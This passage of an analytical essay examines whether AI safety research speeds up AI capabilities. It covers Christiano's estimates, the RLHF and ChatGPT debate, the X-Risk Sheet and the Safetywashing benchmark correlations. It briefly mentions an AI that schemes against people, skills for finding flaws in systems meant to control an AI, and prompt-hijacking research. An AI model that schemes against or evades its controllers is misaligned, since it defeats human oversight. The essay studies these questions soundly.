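Both could be right, because a more dependable product can attract investment that speeds up AI even if the model is no more intelligent. Woodside and Hendrycks had recognised this effect but thought it was very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly.

### Putting numbers on the harm

In a separate comment, Christiano estimated the harm from capabilities externalities as a share of the value of safety research. He multiplied three numbers, *A* × *B* × *C*:

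- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1–10%.
- *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore externalities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- *C* is how many times worse it is to bring capabilities forward by a month than it is good to bring safety research forward by a month. He guessed 10.

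If safety researchers are 10% of the field and *B* is 10%, each month of safety progress brings capabilities forward by a hundredth of a month. With *C* at 10, this does a tenth as much harm as the month of safety progress does good. The result is very sensitive to *B*:

| *B* | Harm as a share of the value of safety work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1–10% |
| 100% | 10–100% |
| 1,000% | 100–1,000% |

At 100%, safety research speeds up capabilities as much as direct work on them would, and the harm could cancel the whole benefit. At 1,000%, the harm at least equals the benefit and may be ten times as large. Christiano thought many people in the safety community put the figure near 100%, or near 1,000% for good alignment work, and he considered this the most important disagreement.

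A unit of labour advances the much larger capabilities field less than it advances the safety field, so under the same guesses *X* is *A* × *C*, which is between 0.1 and 1 and far below 9.

Christiano's final estimate of the harm was nearer 1%, because his simple model had left out better chips and experience with products, which also bring strong AI closer. He added that ruling out 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

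One could estimate *A* roughly by counting safety researchers, though the count depends on who qualifies as one. Christiano gave no data for *B* or *C*. *C* is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how much other useful preparation for AI is under way. An average for *B* could also be misleading if a few ideas cause nearly all the harm. One participant in the earlier exchange thought that safety researchers had produced some of the most valuable ideas in AI, and gave Christiano's early work on human feedback as the main example.

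### Did safety research bring ChatGPT forward?

Hendrycks gave the same example of an OpenAI alignment team using RLHF to build InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022. He argued that the work on InstructGPT made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it would have otherwise, which pushed Google to compete and drew many billions of dollars into AI.

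Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, and thought critics should object to the publicity instead of the research. He wrote that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and had used it for research without attracting attention. Altman's interview gives Christiano some support, since he said that the model for ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months and that OpenAI built the chat product after waiting for someone else to do it. This suggests that the interface mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show that a model without RLHF would have been as popular.

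In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 against the charge that it had done more harm than good. A critic in the comments said RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

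The critic then explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of $200–500 billion a year. Christiano thought an increase of that size was plausible. He guessed that AGI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly towards AGI and might intensify the race between companies.

The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. The example is weak evidence because the account of how Microsoft trained the chatbot was a guess.

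These estimates cover only the downside of the work. A delay of 16 weeks might be acceptable for a method that helps people control strong AI, but even one week would be too long for a method that doesn't.

### Making AI better at safety research

By 2026, some safety researchers wanted to improve certain capabilities deliberately, because AI might soon do much of the work of reducing AI risk and should become good at it before becoming too dangerous. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) suggest selectively improving skills such as reasoning about how to govern and align AI. These skills are hard to train because nobody can check the answers by experiment or proof.

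Cooper and colleagues built three tests of such reasoning. In the main one, models rate 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts, and the researchers compare these ratings with those of experts. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her, but other experts who rated some of them mostly agreed with her. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the combined index, where the estimated ceiling is about 91.

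Hendrycks and Mazeika rejected a similar idea in 2022, when they listed reasoning and contemplation among the capabilities that safety researchers could leave to others. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* offers a reason to reconsider. If disaster is more likely to come from AI "slop" (work that looks good but isn't) than from an AI that schemes against people, then capabilities and alignment researchers want some of the same improvements.

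In a 2026 debate on LessWrong, an opponent of this strategy argued that alignment research and general AI research share many bottlenecks. Models do both badly partly because they reason poorly about messy questions with no checkable answer, so fixing this would speed up AI in general. Techniques also spread. Telling a model to think step by step looked like a modest trick, but it led to a new generation of reasoning models. Faster progress would leave less time for slow projects, such as campaigning for a pause. People also couldn't safely hand alignment research to an AI they didn't trust, however skilled it was. The opponent wasn't confident the strategy would do more harm than good, but thought it was unnecessarily risky because researchers could work on alignment directly.

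A researcher who works on these improvements replied that training on one kind of task usually doesn't help much with others. Someone could make a model much better at debating in Ainu, a language with few living speakers, without making it much better at debating in English. AI companies are already trying so hard to automate AI research that outsiders can add little. The researcher was more worried about skills that would help an AI take over but that companies aren't trying to build, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to control it. Measuring general capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advise, could miss a side effect of that kind.

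The debate depends largely on whether anyone can improve the useful skills without also improving the dangerous ones. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024 as companies released more capable models, much as anomaly detection improves with ImageNet accuracy. Yet some models that outscore their company's other models on many tests don't do so on this one, so the index doesn't measure only general capability. Cooper and colleagues measured existing models but did not try to improve them. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, supporters of the strategy would still need to produce a training method that raises a model's score above the trend without much changing its general capabilities.

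## Did researchers adopt its tests, and do the tests work?

The X-Risk Sheet is a questionnaire by Hendrycks and Mazeika that researchers can complete and attach to a paper. Seven of its 15 items need written answers, and the other eight are boxes to tick. Items 1–8 cover a project's long-term effect on advanced AI, and items 9–14 cover the balance between safety and general capabilities. Item 15 is for clarifications and doubts.

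A tick usually counts against the project. Researchers tick item 5, for instance, if their results rest on strong theoretical assumptions or if they haven't tested them on leading models. Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer is decisive, and they give no rule for combining the answers into a verdict. The reasons for some items are not obvious:

- *Problem difficulty (item 6).* Researchers tick this if no practical system could ever do the task much better than people. A future human-level AI would then do the task about as well as anything could, which would make today's research on it obsolete.
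- *Human unreliability (item 7).* This covers methods that depend on hand-built features, expert supervision or reliable people. One reason is the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. The other is Gilb's law, that any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable.
- *Competitive pressures (item 8).* If a safety method makes a model less capable or less profitable, companies will probably drop it unless regulations require it.
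- *Correlation with general aptitude (item 13).* Researchers tick this if general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people. Such a skill may also come with general intelligence in machines. The inference is shaky, since arithmetic goes with education in people but a pocket calculator needs no general intelligence to do it.

### The sample sheets

One of the five completed sheets covers adversarial training, a way to protect image classifiers from attackers who make tiny changes to a picture. During training, a simulated attacker looks for the most damaging small change to each image, and the classifier learns to give the right label anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect this to proxy misspecification, in which an AI pursues a flawed proxy for human values. A powerful AI will search out the proxy's flaws much as an attacker would, so the proxy has to withstand attack.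 They admit that small changes to images may have no counterpart for goals.

They tick item 8 because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive, and most real-world classifiers don't use it. But in item 9 they cite the same loss of accuracy as evidence that the method improves the safety-capabilities balance. A method that makes models worse at ordinary tasks therefore does well on one half of the sheet and badly on the other. The safest way to satisfy both halves is to leave general capabilities almost unchanged.

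Under item 10, "red teaming", researchers have to name a way their work could speed up capabilities or x-risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention that adversarial training had improved some language models. They consider this a one-off gain from work outside the paper, so they leave items 11 and 12 empty.

All five sample sheets are favourable, and two of them assess papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write. One covers their 2018 work on anomaly detection, and the other covers the paper that introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for measuring whether AI agents behave morally. In the Jiminy Cricket sheet, they disclose that they made a popular software library generate text faster, and that this "contributes to general capabilities research". They still leave item 12 empty because similar tools already existed, although efficiency is on the item's list of general goals.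 In the sheet for a theoretical paper on power-seeking, they answer the red-teaming item only with "N/A".

These judgements may be right, but a reader never sees a bad sheet. For contrast, the answers below are for OpenAI's InstructGPT. They are illustrative, and Hendrycks and Mazeika did not write them.

| Item | Illustrative answer for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| 9. Safety gain compared with capability gain | People who rate answers can penalise harmful ones, which a larger model alone wouldn't achieve. The same ratings also reward competence. |
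| 10. Red teaming | The method made language models more useful to the public, which may have attracted investment and intensified competition. |
| 11. General tasks | Tick. Summarising, answering questions and writing code are ordinary subjects of capabilities research. |
| 12. General goals | Tick. The item's list includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness". |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Tick. In people, skill at following complicated written instructions probably goes with education. |
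| 14. Safety via capabilities | Tick. The safety gains come from the same training that makes the model more useful. |

The sheet can therefore distinguish between kinds of work, at least in a case this clear. But someone who defends InstructGPT, as Christiano did, could accept all four ticks and still argue under item 9 that the safety gain outweighed the side effects, because the boxes record only whether a side effect exists, not how large it is.

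### Who used the sheet

Researchers soon had a financial reason to write about x-risk. A December 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, offered $100,000 in prizes. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, half was for the best papers and half for papers that discussed their relevance to reducing catastrophic or existential risks.

Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won a best-paper award for a way to stop AI agents causing side effects while they complete a task, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) won another best-paper award for *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which shows how simple handwritten inputs can hijack the language model GPT-3. Neither award was for an x-risk analysis.

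Several papers did include a sheet. An early one was *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote. Three others came from researchers outside their circle. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) is about AI that learns from people with different levels of expertise, and *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) is about aligning AI with nations, organisations and individuals at once. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes looking for contradictions in a model's answers when nobody can check whether the answers are correct.

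The quality of the answers varies. In the sheet for *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, the researchers candidly wrote "Not applicable" under direct effects and ticked the box for human unreliability because people had written most of their tests. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* lists its direct effect as clarifying "the preconditions for any real solutions", which is too vague to check.

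*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, also includes a sheet. WMDP measures how much knowledge a model has that could help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and researchers can use it to test methods for making models forget that knowledge. The sheet lists a reduced risk of AI-aided cyberattacks under diffuse effects, a category meant for indirect factors such as safety culture. Reducing that risk is a direct effect, so even people close to the questionnaire's designers mixed up its categories.

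These sheets date from June 2022 to March 2024. Two of the three outside examples appeared within about two months of the workshop. *A Multi-Level Framework* was apparently also a poster there, since *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* describes one on the same subject. The prizes may have prompted some of this work. A few outsiders used the sheet, which is far from routine use in a field that publishes thousands of papers a year.

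One obstacle to adoption was that many machine-learning researchers didn't see the underlying problem as urgent. Thomas Woodside, posting online as ThomasW, cited a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts. It asked about a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI given an incomplete goal does extreme things to whatever the goal leaves out. More than 60% of respondents rated this a low concern at present. The survey predates the guide by six years, so it is evidence of what researchers thought about the problem, not of how they responded to the sheet.

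### Will researchers game it?

A LessWrong commenter compared the sheet to the safety forms that psychology students complete before running a study. The commenter said most students did what they had already planned and adjusted the form just before the deadline, and thought the sheet in the forecasting paper showed the same problem.

That sheet does contain a long chain of reasoning. Better forecasts could improve institutions' decisions, lowering the risk of conflict and so making people less likely to turn AI into weapons. Each step is plausible, but a researcher could build a similar chain for almost any useful technology.

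Woodside, who worked for Hendrycks but was speaking for himself, agreed that people will exploit questionnaires, but he thought they would exploit vagueness and social influence even more. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their work was relevant to safety, and the commenter who found their case unconvincing would have had no written version to assess. A standard form also stops researchers from changing their story for each audience, and makes those who are really working on capabilities either admit it or defend a contorted argument in public.

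Woodside's defence depends on someone reading the sheets critically. He conceded that if funders only look at which boxes are ticked, "no x-risk sheet can save them". He was also wary of every conference requiring a sheet, and preferred to ask for one from papers that are presented as AI safety work or whose authors want safety funding. But people who want funding have the strongest reason to slant their answers.

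### Measuring instead of asking

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a team that included Hendrycks and Mazeika, later tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. In *Safetywashing*, they examined whether scores on popular safety benchmarks rise with general capabilities. If they do, a company can train a larger model and present its better scores as progress in safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

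They began with 26 chat models and 12 capabilities benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and put the results in a table *B* with a row for each model. Then they computed the first principal component, *PC*₁, which is the weighted mix of the 12 benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is

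$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. For each safety benchmark, the researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking by safety score with their ranking by capabilities score. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings match, around 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other.

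| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of a conversation, with another model as judge | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
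| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. MT-Bench correlated more strongly with capabilities than a typical capabilities benchmark did, and Chatbot Arena slightly less strongly.

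The researchers also found that Google DeepMind had misused one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, by reporting it as a safety metric. The questions in this version have answers that are clear from the text, and BBQ's creators included them only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on this version have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities.

### How the 2022 advice held up

The results support Hendrycks and Mazeika's complaint about human preferences, since scores on the two preference benchmarks largely tracked general capabilities. The results also support the decision to separate truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, because TruthfulQA, which researchers often use to study truthfulness and deception, mostly measured accuracy.

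The advice to work on calibration survives only with the right metric. Root-mean-square calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy in language models. The Brier score, another common measure, had one of 95.5%. The Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error:

$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}[(p_c - c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[p_c(1-p_c)]$$

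Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Suppose one model is always 50% confident and right half the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09. A lower score is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

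Tests of robustness to attack divide in a similar way. Fixed collections of hard examples have become tests of general ability. ANLI scores have an 81.5% correlation with general ability, and scores on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, have a 97.9% correlation with ordinary image accuracy. Attacks that a computer optimises against a model give a different result. For one such attack on image classifiers, the correlation with accuracy was −41.8% across 63 adversarially trained models, which fits the 2022 sheet's point that this kind of robustness lowers accuracy. So Hendrycks's claim to Christiano that most work on resisting attacks doesn't affect ordinary accuracy was right for only some of the tests.

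ETHICS correlates more strongly with capabilities than either preference benchmark does. This result is more awkward because in 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that researchers teach models lasting human values instead of preferences about tasks, and Hendrycks had helped create ETHICS for that purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowing what is ethical correlates with capability, while a tendency to act ethically may not, as the MACHIAVELLI result indicates. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring how each new test correlates with capabilities.

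They left out transparency, anomaly detection (the 2022 paper's running example) and hidden backdoors (the subject of another sample sheet) because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks.

### What a correlation can't show

A high correlation means that more capable models score better on a benchmark, not that research on the benchmark makes models more capable, which is what Hendrycks and Mazeika meant by a capabilities externality. Larger training runs could raise both capabilities and benchmark scores even if a particular safety method raised only the benchmark scores. Research on a benchmark with a low correlation can also have side effects. For example, the faster text generation in the Jiminy Cricket project would have helped capabilities research regardless of how the project's moral scores correlated with capabilities.

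A direct test would apply a safety method to one model and measure safety and capabilities before and after. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended this in 2022, and they had done something close to it in 2018, when they improved anomaly detection with little change in accuracy. Ren and colleagues considered requiring researchers to hold the model constant, but they thought people would ignore the rule once a benchmark became popular. For example, early researchers on degraded images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later ones moved away from them. This is a good reason to design benchmarks that are hard to misuse, but a correlation still doesn't measure a method's side effects.

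The sample is also small. If the 26 models were a random selection, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about 0% to 70%. Correlations near 80% are still clearly high, but low ones are hard to distinguish from moderate ones. The correlations can also change as companies adopt new training methods, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking them regularly.

Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should set aside problems that larger models will solve anyway and work on those that will persist. This follows only if the benchmark measures the danger. A high score on MT-Bench might mean that scale is solving alignment, or that MT-Bench misses the rare situations in which a capable model would pursue the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that current alignment benchmarks don't capture such cases if those cases persist as models improve.

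By 2024 Hendrycks and Mazeika still wanted research to improve safety relative to capabilities, but they and their co-authors trusted verbal arguments much less. *Safetywashing* presents intuitive arguments for and against several research areas, labels them "dubious", and shows that the measurements often don't match them. It also calls alignment theory counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning safety research, a harsher view than the 2022 paper's, which held that abstract work had real benefits. Ren and colleagues ask developers of new safety benchmarks to report the correlation with capabilities. This replaces the guess based on people in item 13 of the X-Risk Sheet with data from models. Item 9, however, still invites the kind of verbal argument that they tell researchers not to rely on.
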